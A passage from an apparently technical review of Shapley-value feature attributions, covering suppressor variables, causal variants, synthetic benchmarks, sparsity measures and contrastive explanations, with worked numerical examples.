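The target is Z, so the model is always exactly right. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example with this structure. A disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure also varies with age. A good model subtracts the part of blood pressure due to age. Age then improves the prediction although it is not associated with the disease. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable.

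For the input (3, 1), the prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0. The marginal attributions are each feature's term in the model, (3, −1). For the conditional ones we need the coalition values. Half of the variance of x1 comes from Z, so knowing only that x1 = 3 gives an expected output of 1.5. Knowing only x2 gives 0. Knowing both gives 2. The attributions are therefore

- x1: 1/2·(1.5 − 0) + 1/2·(2 − 0) = 1.75
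- x2: 1/2·(0 − 0) + 1/2·(2 − 1.5) = 0.25

Both formulations give x2 a nonzero attribution, but with opposite signs. The conditional attribution of x2 is x1/4 − x2/2, so it also depends on x1. At (3, 0), for example, x2 gets 0.75 even though it has its average value.

Both attributions are defensible. If someone enters 0 instead of 1 for x2, the output rises from 2 to 3, as the marginal attribution of −1 implies. The conditional attribution is not zero because, once we know x1, learning x2 improves our estimate of the target. But neither attribution is evidence that x2 is related to the target.

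*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the corresponding formulas for a two-class target. The suppressor again gets non-zero credit under both formulations, as it does under several methods not based on Shapley values. Keeping only the highest-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

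Haufe and colleagues treat this as a failure of correctness. They argue that researchers usually define an explanation by the algorithm that produces it, so there is nothing independent to check it against. As a minimum, they propose the statistical association property, under which a feature should get non-zero importance only if it is associated with the target. They consider this property necessary for most intended uses of explanations, including finding a model's faults and making scientific discoveries.

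Auditing for discrimination is one of these purposes. Suppose x1 is an applicant's test score, Z is ability and N is the advantage gained from private tuition. The model's output equals Z, which is independent of tuition, but the marginal attribution of −1 for tuition might lead an auditor to conclude that the model treats tutored applicants unfairly. If the auditor then had x2 removed, the model would use the test score alone, and its output would have a correlation of 0.71 with tuition.

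The property is too strict as a general rule, however. Suppose two fair coins take the values −1 and 1, and the target is their product. Each coin is independent of the target, so the property requires both to get zero, although together they determine the target completely. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use a product of this kind to argue that looking at one feature at a time isn't enough. (Their version has the coins at 0 and 1, which doesn't quite work, because learning that one coin is 1 raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2.)

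Wilming and colleagues found a Shapley value function that gives the suppressor zero. It multiplies each coalition member's standardised weight in the full model by that feature's correlation with the target, then adds up the products. In the example above, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. This result depends on keeping the full model's weights. If we instead train a new model for each coalition, x1 alone explains half of the target's variance, x2 alone explains none and the two together explain all of it. The Shapley formula then gives x2 a quarter of the credit. Either way, these numbers describe the model's accuracy over the whole dataset and can't explain an individual prediction.

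### What causal Shapley values add

The marginal formulation intervenes on the numbers in the computer. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, intervene on the features in the world:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid \mathrm{do}(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The "do" means that something outside the system sets the features in S to these values. This changes the features they affect, but not the features that normally cause them.

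In the running example, whether x2 should get 0 or 1.07 therefore depends on the causal structure. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 makes x1 equal 1 in 90% of cases, and the attributions are the conditional ones. If x1 causes x2, or something else causes both, setting x2 doesn't affect x1, which still equals 1 half the time, and the attributions are the marginal ones. All of these causal structures are compatible with the same data, so the data alone can't determine which attributions are right.

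Causal Shapley values don't solve the suppressor problem. The next table shows the results of several versions for the input (3, 1), assuming that x2 causes x1, just as age affects blood pressure.

| Version | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Conditional | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Causal Shapley | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Asymmetric, with conditional values | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
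| cc-Shapley | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |

Causal Shapley values still explain the model's output, and setting blood pressure to 3 without changing age raises that output to 3. Do-Shapley values, from Jung and colleagues, explain the target instead of the model's output. Both features get a value of zero because neither causes the disease in this example. That is correct about the causes but doesn't help explain a prediction. Asymmetric Shapley values, from Frye and colleagues, average only over orders in which causes join before their effects. Age joins first here, when it adds nothing to the output.

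Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley specifically for suppressors. They motivate it with a simulated patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading. At a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 99% if the carbohydrate intake was 20 and less than 0.1% if it was 100, because the larger breakfast accounts for the reading. Conditional attributions therefore make carbohydrates appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and a careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast is protective.

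The proposed solution is to observe the feature under study but intervene on the others. Observing a high glucose reading makes carbohydrates informative about diabetes, because carbohydrates could explain the reading. If someone sets the reading artificially, carbohydrates can't explain it, so they get an attribution of zero. In the table, x2 gets zero for the same reason.

The drawback is that the attributions no longer come from a single game. The expected target is 2 when x1 is observed and x2 is set, but 0 when x2 is observed and x1 is set. The coalition of both features therefore has no single value, so the efficiency axiom cannot be applied, and the attributions sum to 1.75 instead of 2.

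Martin and Haufe also applied cc-Shapley to measurements of eight proteins, predicting one from the other seven and taking the causal relationships among them as known. For two of the proteins, the conditional attributions differed noticeably from the results of analysing each protein alone, and cc-Shapley removed much of the difference. This is consistent with their theory, but nobody knows the correct attributions for these data. Agreement with one-feature analyses is also weak support, because they themselves argue that such analyses are insufficient.

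There is no consensus on which causal version to use. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that asymmetric Shapley values give a cause no credit for working together with its effects, because the cause always joins before them. Their alternative, DAG-SHAP, assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of the features, which separates a feature's direct influence on the prediction from its influence through another feature. They report that only DAG-SHAP satisfies all four properties they consider critical, though they chose the properties themselves.

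Any error in the causal graph carries over into the attributions from all these methods. If x2 were a second sensor recording the same interference as x1, setting its reading would not affect x1, and the causal Shapley values would be (3, −1) instead of (2.5, −0.5). Researchers can sometimes recover the graph from the data, for example when all relationships are linear and the noise is not normally distributed, but they usually need expert knowledge. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left causal formulations out of their comparison because of these assumptions and the computing time.

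### Synthetic data with known relationships

To measure truthfulness directly, researchers need data whose generating process they control. They build a dataset, train a model on it, and check whether the highest attributions go to the right features. They know the truth about the data, but the model may not have learned it, unlike in tests that use a model built with a known mechanism. Wilming and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark of theirs with 64 features and known relationships, in which most explanation methods assigned importance to suppressors. Other benchmarks keep some realism by adding artificial brain lesions to real scans or, like the gene experiment, by simulating only the labels.

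Benchmarks can give conflicting results because they use different definitions of truth. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, crediting a gene that is merely correlated with a causal gene counts as an error. The same attribution is acceptable under the statistical association property, because the gene is associated with the simulated drug response. Conditional attributions could therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on another.

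The scores also depend on the model. Replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net improved the marginal attributions with the same formulation, so a comparison of formulations should use the same models. Synthetic data are most useful for finding failures. One counterexample is enough to show that a method can credit a feature unrelated to the target, but success on a simulation is weak evidence of how the method will perform on real data with a different causal structure.

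Removal tests can't replace this kind of benchmark. In the suppressor example, the model's mean squared error rises from 0 to 2 if we delete the term for x1, and from 0 to 1 if we delete the term for x2. By this test, x2 is half as important as x1, and a method that gives x2 credit looks faithful. Haufe and colleagues argue that removal tests in general fail in the same way as the methods they are supposed to check.

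### Agreement with expert rankings

With real data, expert judgement usually substitutes for a known process. Experts can mark or rank the important features before seeing any attributions, or they can judge the attributions afterwards. A ranking made beforehand allows a numerical comparison, such as a rank correlation or the overlap between the top few features.

The result depends on how the experts interpret the question. In the running example, an expert asked which features are most informative about the outcome should rank them x1, x2, x3, which gives a rank correlation of 1 for the conditional attributions and 0.5 for the marginal ones. An expert asked which features cause the outcome should rank them x1, x3, x2, and the two scores swap. Experts asked only which features are "important" must each choose which of these questions to answer.

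High agreement shows that an explanation is plausible to experts, but not that the model works as they suppose. An explanation of the watermark classifier that pointed to the object would score well but misrepresent the model. Agreement may be low because the model learned a spurious relationship, the attributions misrepresent the model, the experts don't know about a real pattern, or the feature is a suppressor that no expert would list. To distinguish these causes, an analyst could first check the attributions against the model, then test the model on data where the suspicious relationship is absent. If the classifier fails on images without watermarks, the explanation was right that the model relied on the watermark, and the experts were right that it shouldn't have.

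Experts' judgements are less reliable if they have already seen the attributions, because the explanation can change their minds. Haufe and colleagues cite evidence that people accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is correct. They also describe how an explanation method may repeatedly highlight the same suppressor until its users come to believe that the feature carries information about the target. Agreement between the method and its users would then rise as the users' beliefs became less accurate.

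### Decisions as a stand-in for truthfulness

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues assessed truthfulness by whether an explanation helped or hindered an analyst's decisions, rather than by asking people to rank features. Participants saw a case with the model's score and an explanation, then decided whether the case was a risk. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the recorded label. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, so most participants' decisions are a weak guide to expert knowledge.

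Decision accuracy matters in its own right, but it can change for reasons unrelated to whether the attributions are true. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases and an analyst working alone is right in 80%. Any explanation that leads the analyst to accept every score will raise their accuracy to 90%, even if its attributions are random numbers. A truthful explanation could lower their accuracy if it shows a real but unfamiliar pattern that makes them distrust the model and overrule correct predictions.

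No formulation reliably improved accuracy in the study, but the eight may still differ in truthfulness. Participants could also see the model's score and look up the raw feature values, so they may have based their decisions on those and paid little attention to the attributions. A more direct test of truthfulness would have been to ask the professional analysts, before they saw any explanation, which features should matter in each case and in which direction, and then compare their answers with the attributions.

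## Sparsity: how few features carry the attribution

An expert can only judge an explanation that is short enough to take in. The fraud dataset in the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues has 54 features, so a full explanation has 54 numbers, and an analyst with a queue of payments to review will not read them all. Canha calls this property selectivity and measures it by the size of the explanation. A Shapley attribution has one number per feature, so its size is fixed by the number of features. Researchers therefore measure sparsity, the extent to which a few of those numbers account for the whole attribution.

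### Five measures

The simplest measure is the number of features whose attribution exceeds a threshold. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025), for example, uses a threshold of zero. It found 20 to 25 features with positive attributions in each SHAP explanation of one detector with 92 features, and 16 to 20 for another with 83. The minimal explanations from VoTE-XAI, a logic-based method, contained only 6 to 15 features for the first detector and 4 to 6 for the second. But a threshold of zero counts an attribution of 0.0001 the same as one of 5, and it excludes negative attributions. Part of the gap may therefore come from the counting method.

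Another way to measure sparsity, which avoids the threshold, is to sort the features by absolute attribution and count how many it takes to reach 80% of the total absolute attribution.

Three other measures use all the attributions at once. The L1/L2 ratio, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use, divides the sum of the absolute attributions by the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\frac{L_1}{L_2}=\frac{\sum_i|\phi_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i\phi_i^2}}$$

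It runs from 1, when one feature has all the credit, to √d, when all d features have equal shares. Lower is sparser. Bhatt and colleagues instead measure complexity, the entropy of the shares p_i = |φ_i| / Σ|φ_j|:

$$\mu_C=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

This runs from 0 to ln d, and again lower is sparser. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth, rises with sparsity. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, it is

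$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}p_{(k)}\,\frac{d-k+\tfrac12}{d}$$

and runs from 0 to 1 − 1/d. The next table applies all five to the running example.

| Measure | Zero baseline | Marginal | Conditional | Sparsest possible | Densest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features with a non-zero attribution | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Features needed for 80% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| L1/L2 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.73 |
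| Entropy | 0.45 | 0.52 | 1.06 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Gini | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0 |

The conditional attributions are the densest by all five measures. The 80% count makes the marginal attributions look twice as dense as the baseline ones, but only because x1 has 79% of the credit in the marginal attributions and 83% in the baseline ones. Squaring the L1/L2 ratio makes it easier to interpret, since k equal attributions give a ratio of √k. By this measure, the conditional explanation is about as dense as one with 2.8 equal features, and the other two are about as dense as one with 1.4 or 1.5.

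### Scale, extra features and empty explanations

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, propose six criteria for choosing a measure, four of them from the economics of inequality. In the table, "yes" means the measure always meets the criterion.

| Criterion | Threshold count | 80% count | L1/L2 | Entropy | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood: moving credit from a larger attribution to a smaller one reduces sparsity | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
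| Scaling: multiplying every attribution by the same number changes nothing | Only for a threshold of zero | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rising tide: adding the same amount to every attribution's size reduces sparsity | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloning: repeating the whole list changes nothing | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bill Gates: once one attribution is large enough, raising it further increases sparsity | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
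| Babies: adding a feature with zero attribution increases sparsity | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Of the fifteen measures that Hurley and Rickard compare, only the Gini coefficient meets all six criteria. Their table marks the L1/L2 ratio, which they write as L2/L1, as failing the rising-tide test, but this looks like an error. In their test case, the sizes 1, 3 and 5 become 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, and L1/L2 rises from 1.52 to 1.57, as it should.

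Meeting all six is not obviously an advantage for explanations. If four features share the credit equally, the L1/L2 ratio is 2 whether the model has 6 features or 54, but the Gini coefficient is 0.33 with 6 features and 0.93 with 54. A reader has four features to think about either way, so L1/L2 or entropy is the better measure of how much someone must read. The Gini coefficient shows what proportion of the available features matter, and adding useless columns to the dataset can raise it.

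L1/L2 and entropy have the opposite problem, because their maximum grows with the number of features. Bhatt and colleagues report an average entropy of 1.36 for SHAP explanations of a model with four flower measurements, and 2.33 for a model with 17 medical features. The first is lower but is 98% of its maximum, compared with 82% for the second. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, whose datasets have 6 to 54 features, therefore report average ranks for sparsity, as they do for attribution error. Another option is the Hoyer measure, which rescales L1/L2 to a range of 0 to 1 and fails only the cloning test.

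Only the threshold count depends on the scale of the attributions. With a threshold of 0.5, the marginal explanation (2.75, 0, 0.75) has two important features, but it has none if we express the model's output in units ten times as large. The other measures treat attributions of a thousandth and attributions of a thousand alike, which is a drawback when the prediction is close to the reference and there is almost nothing to explain.

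In the extreme case, all the attributions are zero, as in the running example when the reference has x1 = x3 = 1. The counts are then 0, which looks like perfect sparsity, while the other three measures are undefined because they divide zero by zero. A study has to exclude such cases or assign them a score by convention. Estimated attributions are rarely exactly zero, and noise makes them look dense. If 22 attributions are only independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and equal variance, L1/L2 is about 3.7, out of a maximum of 4.7.

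### Why correlated features make explanations denser

The running example's model uses two features, but the conditional formulation gives credit to three, because some of x1's credit goes to x2. The more often x1 and x2 agree, the more evenly the credit spreads. The L1/L2 ratio rises from 1.23 when they agree half the time to 1.47 at 70%, 1.67 at 90% and 1.70 when they always agree.

With more features, the effect can be much larger. Suppose a model uses only one of ten sensors whose readings are always identical to each other. The marginal formulation assigns all the credit to that sensor, for a ratio of 1. The conditional formulation assigns a tenth to each sensor, for a ratio of 3.16, the highest possible with ten features. A dense conditional explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model uses many features.

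Efficiency does not prevent any of this, because it fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is spread across the features. In the running example, the total is the same whether the attributions are (3.5, 0, 0), which is as sparse as possible, or about 1.17 each, which is as dense as possible. When the signs differ, efficiency doesn't fix the sum of the absolute attributions either.

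*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists sensitivity to feature correlations as a limitation of Shapley attributions in general. In the marginal formulation, the density of an explanation also depends on how the model was trained. If the training method spreads the model's weights over all ten sensors, as an Elastic Net tends to do, the marginal explanation is dense too, although another model with the same predictions on real data could have a sparse one.

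Conditioning can also make an explanation sparser. In the suppressor example from the section on truthfulness, the ratio is 1.26 for the marginal attributions (3, −1) and 1.13 for the conditional ones (1.75, 0.25). The model subtracts x2 to correct x1, and conditioning hides most of that correction.

Spreading seems to be more common in practice. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that the conditional formulation produced the densest attributions of the eight on average, which they explain by correlations in the data. They are probably right, though errors in this formulation's amortiser could account for some of the density.

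### The same ranking with different Gini values

Attributions can rank features identically and still differ in sparsity. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, show this with a linear model that predicts the prices of 807 mobile phones. They compare three sets of scores. Two are average absolute attributions from SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input. The third divides the variance of the model's predictions among the features. In this explained-variance game, v(S) is the variance that remains when only the features in S vary and the others stay at a baseline.

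The researchers divide that variance using the nucleolus, another rule from cooperative game theory. A coalition's excess is its value minus the total its members receive. The nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. For a linear model, it gives the same result as the Shapley formula for the same game.

All three methods rank the phone features identically, so they share a deletion score of 0.980. Each also needs three features to reach 80%. But their Gini values are 0.616 for the nucleolus, 0.556 for SHAP and 0.531 for LIME.

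Part of this gap arises because variance is measured in squared units. If one of two independent features has three times the effect of the other, it gets 75% of the average absolute attribution but 90% of the variance. The Gini values also include two features that the model ignores. Without them, the values would fall to 0.46, 0.38 and 0.34, although the explanations would be practically the same.

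The differences are larger for the second model, a tree ensemble that forecasts the size of retail orders from 15 features. TreeSHAP needs 10 features to reach 80% of the attribution (Gini 0.257), and the nucleolus needs 6 (Gini 0.587). However, the Shapley values of the explained-variance game also need 6 (Gini 0.581), so almost all of the gap comes from the choice of game. The model had no skill on new orders, and Delbianco and Tohmé warn against reading its attributions as findings about customers.

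These scores are global, with one number per feature for the whole model. We can't use them to judge how sparse the explanation of a single prediction is, because averaging tends to make attributions denser. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, the explanations (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have only one nonzero attribution, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), is as dense as possible. If different features matter for different orders, TreeSHAP's global scores could be dense even though every individual explanation was sparse.

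The marginal formulation also averages attributions, but over references instead of cases. In the running example, the attributions against three of the four kinds of reference have ratios of 1.18, 1 and 1. The fourth attribution is all zeros, so it has no ratio. The average of the four attributions has a ratio of 1.23, which is higher than any of the individual ratios.

### Showing only the top features

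The easiest way to shorten an explanation is to compute all the attributions and display the k largest. The full set still satisfies efficiency, but the displayed numbers no longer add up to the difference being explained. With k = 1, the running example would show 2.75 of the 3.5 under the marginal formulation and 1.62 under the conditional one.

The share of attribution that a fixed k can leave out depends on the total number of features. The four largest attributions always cover at least two thirds of the absolute total when there are six features, but can cover as little as 7% when there are 54. Adding a bar for "all other features" restores the sum, but hidden attributions of +3 and −3 would cancel and appear as zero. Separate bars for the positive and negative remainders avoid this.

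When every explanation on the screen has only four bars, the reader never sees the full set of attributions. An L1/L2 sparsity score computed from the full set then mainly indicates how much the bars leave out.

### Penalised estimation

The alternative is to build sparsity into the estimate. The Shapley regression can include a penalty on the absolute attributions, known as an ℓ1 penalty:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2+\lambda\sum_i|\phi_i|$$

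A larger λ makes more attributions exactly zero, but the penalty conflicts with efficiency. If the attributions must sum to 3.5 and none is negative, their absolute values also sum to 3.5, so the penalty is the same for every candidate and has no effect. The penalty can only work here if we drop the efficiency constraint.

Once λ is large enough to remove one feature in the conditional game, the attributions are (0.80, 0.25, 0), which sum to 1.05. The usual fix is to keep the selected features and refit the regression with the constraint, which gives (2.03, 1.48, 0). These attributions sum to 3.5 and are sparser than before, with a ratio of 1.40. But the procedure has removed x3, which the model uses, and increased the credit of x2, which the model ignores.

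*Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) criticises the ℓ1 penalty for this shrinkage, for the tuning it requires, and for often selecting the wrong features when features are correlated. The paper proposes limiting the number of non-zero attributions directly, with an ℓ0 constraint. This avoids the shrinkage but wouldn't help x3, because no sparsity constraint can correct a value function that credits the wrong features. The best two-feature solution of the conditional game, with efficiency enforced, is again (2.03, 1.48, 0).

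The proposed method, sparse isotonic Shapley regression, also learns a transformation of the coalition values that makes them closer to additive. Efficiency then holds only approximately and only for the transformed values, so the attributions on the original scale may not sum to the total. The algorithm requires the value of every coalition, so it can handle only a small number of features, even if it keeps few of them.

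On prostate cancer data, the method explains the accuracy of models that predict tumour volume from eight clinical measurements. Ordinary Shapley values rank invasion of the seminal vesicles third, with more than 10% of the importance, while the new method gives it almost none. The paper defends this result on the grounds that standard variable selection also drops the measurement and that its p-value in the full model is 0.6. These checks show that the measurement adds little once the others are known, but it could still be informative by itself, as x2 is in the running example.

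### When the model itself uses many features

Canha reports a common view that explanations should be very short "even if the world is more complex". Bhatt and colleagues accept that an explanation using every feature may be faithful, but worry that people will not understand it. Neither point shows that sparser attributions are more accurate. For the zero baseline, the attributions (0, 6, 0) give all the credit to x2, which the model does not use, yet they have the best possible L1/L2 ratio, 1. The correct attributions, (5, 0, 1), score worse.

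Suppose a credit model adds up 20 independent warning flags with equal weights, and an applicant has all of them. If each flag is equally common in the data, the correct explanation is completely dense, with a ratio of 4.47. Showing only four flags would leave out 80% of the reasons, and the choice of which four would be arbitrary. An applicant who cleared those four might expect to be accepted, only to be refused again. A sparse explanation of this model is misleading unless it states how much it omits.

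Shortening the display is safer than penalising the estimate, because the full attributions remain available. Canha recommends letting users adjust the size of the explanation, since an expert may want all the reasons and a layperson only some. Users may not prefer short explanations, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that sparser ones were associated with lower confidence among analysts.

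If correlated features make the explanation dense, grouping them loses less than dropping some. Treating x1 and x2 as a single player in the conditional game assigns 2.75 to the pair and 0.75 to x3. The explanation has two entries, satisfies efficiency and keeps the feature that the penalised versions removed. But it no longer divides the credit between x1 and x2, so it cannot show that the model uses only one of them.

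## Contrastivity: explaining a difference from a stated alternative

People often shorten explanations by leaving out what the actual case shares with the one they expected. An applicant who asks why a lender rejected her usually wants to know how she differs from the people it accepted. Contrastivity is the extent to which an explanation expresses such a difference. Canha counts an explanation as contrastive if it compares the input with a reference point, which can be another input or a fixed output such as the average prediction.

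By efficiency, every Shapley attribution explains the difference between the prediction and the average output over the references, so it meets that condition. The person asking may not be interested in that difference.

### The references set the question

Suppose the output of the running example is a risk score, and the lender accepts anyone who scores below 3. The only possible scores are 0, 4 and 6, so the accepted applicants are those with x1 = 0. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), who scores 6, the calculations in the first section give four different explanations.

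| References | Average score | Attributions | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (marginal) | 2.5 | (2.75, 0, 0.75) | Why is this score above average? |
| The input (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (5, 0, 1) | Why does it differ from the score with every feature at zero? |
| Accepted applicants only | 0 | (5.5, 0, 0.5) | What separates her from the people the lender accepted? |
| The counterfactual (0, 1, 1) | 0 | (6, 0, 0) | What separates her from the most similar acceptable input? |

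The attributions in the last three rows all sum to 6, but x3's share falls from 17% to 8% to 0%. Her value x3 = 1 can contribute to the difference only if a reference has x3 = 0. This is true of the all-zeros reference and half of the accepted applicants, but not of the counterfactual.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game: Explaining Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Values*, argue that the person asking for an explanation should choose the references deliberately instead of treating them as a technical detail. If a grading program gives an essay a B+, for example, they suggest comparing it with the essays that got an A−, not with every essay submitted. (Marques-Silva and colleagues wrote a different paper with the same main title.)

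They show the effect on a model of LendingClub loans with five features. The model gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. When the borrower was compared with all applications, whose average score was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts got an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all got 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applications only, whose average was 0.05, recent accounts got 0.11 and the other three got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03.

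The second explanation distributes about 0.09 more among the features, which is the gap between the average application and the average accepted one. The borrower's credit score, income and debt ratio were probably typical of applicants overall but worse than those of people who got loans. Someone who saw only the first explanation could conclude that these features played no part in the rejection.

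### One reference at a time

Merrick and Taly build their argument on single-reference games, their name for baseline games in which any input can serve as the reference. The attributions against a pool of references are the average of the attributions in these games, as in the four-reference calculation in the first section. This average can hide large attributions in individual games. One of their models predicts hourly bicycle rentals, and for a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day got an attribution of only 3, compared with 47 for temperature. But the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the single-reference games. Its attribution was strongly positive against some references and strongly negative against others, so the average was close to zero.

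This spread also made the average hard to estimate. A random sample of 100 references gave an average of −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15.

Merrick and Taly group references that produce similar attributions, which shows differences that are lost in the average. They tried this on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, to explain its low prediction for a highly educated person. Capital gains had an average attribution of −0.03, almost all of it from the 4.4% of references against which its attribution was −0.70. More than half of the references were people with predictions similar to this person's, so there was little difference to explain. Against another 10%, the main reasons for the low prediction were marital status (−0.28), relationship (−0.15) and education (−0.15).

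The uniform formulation gives a very different result for the same case. It attributes −0.79 to capital gains and little to any other feature, because nearly all its references have a capital gain, even though over 90% of the people in the data have none.

Conditional attributions can't be decomposed in this way. Their pool of references changes with the coalition, so the explanation doesn't compare the applicant with a fixed group of people. The other formulations are better for a user who wants to choose or inspect the contrast.

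### References close to the input

Even accepted applicants can be a poor comparison if they differ from the rejected one in almost every respect. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, therefore choose a new pool for each input. Their method, counterfactual SHAP, takes the 100 training rows closest to x among those with the other prediction, measuring distance as the total difference in the features' percentile ranks. It then computes ordinary marginal attributions against these rows. An applicant with a new account and no mortgage is then compared mostly with accepted people in a similar position, rather than with long-standing homeowners.

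A positive attribution means that her current value for a feature raises the risk score compared with the references. Even with close references, it doesn't show whether she should increase or decrease that value, because the references could have higher values or lower ones. Albini and colleagues therefore add a "derived trend" for each feature, an arrow that points up if the references' average value is above hers and down if it is below.

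The test simulates a user who acts on the explanation. The user changes only the k features with the largest positive attributions, moving each in the direction of its trend until the prediction flips. The proportions between the changes are random, since different people find different things easy to change. An explanation has higher "counterfactual-ability" if the total shift in percentile ranks is smaller.

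The experiment used tree ensembles on three datasets, with up to 4,000 cases with an unfavourable prediction from each. The strongest competitor was SHAP using as references all training rows with the other prediction, a version of the filtered formulation. The table shows the percentage of cases in which counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller change, minus the percentage in which it led to a larger one.

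| References per input | Features changed | Home-equity credit | LendingClub | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −8.6 | −28.0 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 5 | −31.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 3.7 | 7.7 | −37.0 |

With 100 references, the method wins on all three datasets if the user changes at least two features, but loses on two of them if the user changes only one. Albini and colleagues summarise these results as a win on all three. With a single reference, the method does badly in most settings. They attribute this to one point giving little information about where the decision boundary lies.

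The references don't account for all of the gains. Ordinary SHAP has no derived trends, so the researchers gave each feature a fixed direction based on its correlation with the outcome across the whole training set. Counterfactual SHAP therefore differed in both attributions and directions, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The directions probably matter a good deal. On the wine data, a pool of 1,000 of the 3,428 training rows can't be very close to the input, so its attributions should resemble the competitor's. The score of −37.0 is hard to explain unless the derived trends were worse than the fixed directions.

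These results also may not apply to the counterfactual formulation that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested. They generated its references with DiCE, a program that searches for altered inputs, whereas nearest neighbours are real rows of data.

### Measuring whether explanations differ

Counterfactual-ability depends on assumptions about how people behave, whereas other measures only compare explanations with each other. Canha describes one of these, target sensitivity, from Nauta and colleagues. It requires an explanation to highlight different features for different classes. According to Nauta and colleagues, researchers had applied it only to heatmaps.

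Comparing the attributions for different classes on the same input is uninformative if there are only two classes. Their probabilities sum to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. With the same references, the attributions for "rejected" are therefore those for "accepted" with the signs reversed, for any value function. Canha's version for tabular data compares two inputs instead. It slightly changes the input to make the model change its prediction (an adversarial attack), then measures the distance between the attributions before and after.

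Oliveira e Silva and colleagues divide this kind of distance by the change in output. For an input x′ on the other side of the decision boundary, their contrastivity score is

$$\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2}{|f(x)-f(x')|+\delta}$$

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Higher is better, although they use the same ratio for small perturbations as a measure of instability, where lower is better. The next table applies it to the running example with x′ = (0, 1, 1), ignoring δ.

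| Formulation | Attributions of x | Attributions of x′ | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | (5, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 0.85 |
| Marginal | (2.75, 0, 0.75) | (−2.75, 0, 0.25) | (5.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.92 |
| Conditional | (1.62, 1.07, 0.82) | (−3.88, 1.07, 0.32) | (5.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.92 |

The marginal and conditional formulations get identical scores, even though only the conditional one gives x2 any credit. The two inputs differ only in x1, so a coalition without x1 has the same value for both inputs. Once x1 is known, x2 adds no information about the output, so a coalition with x1 has the same value under both formulations. The conditional credit for x2 is 1.07 for both inputs, so it cancels when one attribution is subtracted from the other.

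When x′ = (0, 0, 1), x1 and x2 agree, as they usually do in the data. The marginal score is still 0.92, but the conditional score drops to 0.65. A comparison of formulations can therefore depend on how researchers generate x′.

The ratio mostly measures how concentrated the differences in attribution are. By efficiency, the differences in the last example sum to the change in output, as long as both explanations start from the same average output. If the differences also all have the same sign, the ratio is the reciprocal of their L1/L2 sparsity ratio. It then ranges from 1/√d, when every feature's attribution changes equally, to 1, when only one changes. This may help explain why the filtered formulation ranked first on both sparsity and contrastivity in the study.

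The score doesn't depend on which features changed or in which direction. A method that always assigned the entire output to x2 would give (0, 6, 0) for one input and (0, 0, 0) for the other. It would get a perfect score of 1, although x2 is the same in both inputs and the model ignores it. Reversing all the signs in the zero-baseline explanations would leave their score at 0.85.

Scores can also go far above 1. In the model x1 + x2, moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1.1) changes the marginal attributions by −1 and 1.1 but the output by only 0.1, for a ratio of about 15. The ratio can also exceed 1 when each input is compared with rows that have the opposite outcome. If we explain x against rows with output 0, and x′ = (0, 1, 1) against rows with output 6, the attributions are (5.5, 0, 0.5) and (−6, 0, 0), and the ratio is 1.92. The score is high because the two explanations use different reference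 rows.

### Predicting the effect of a change

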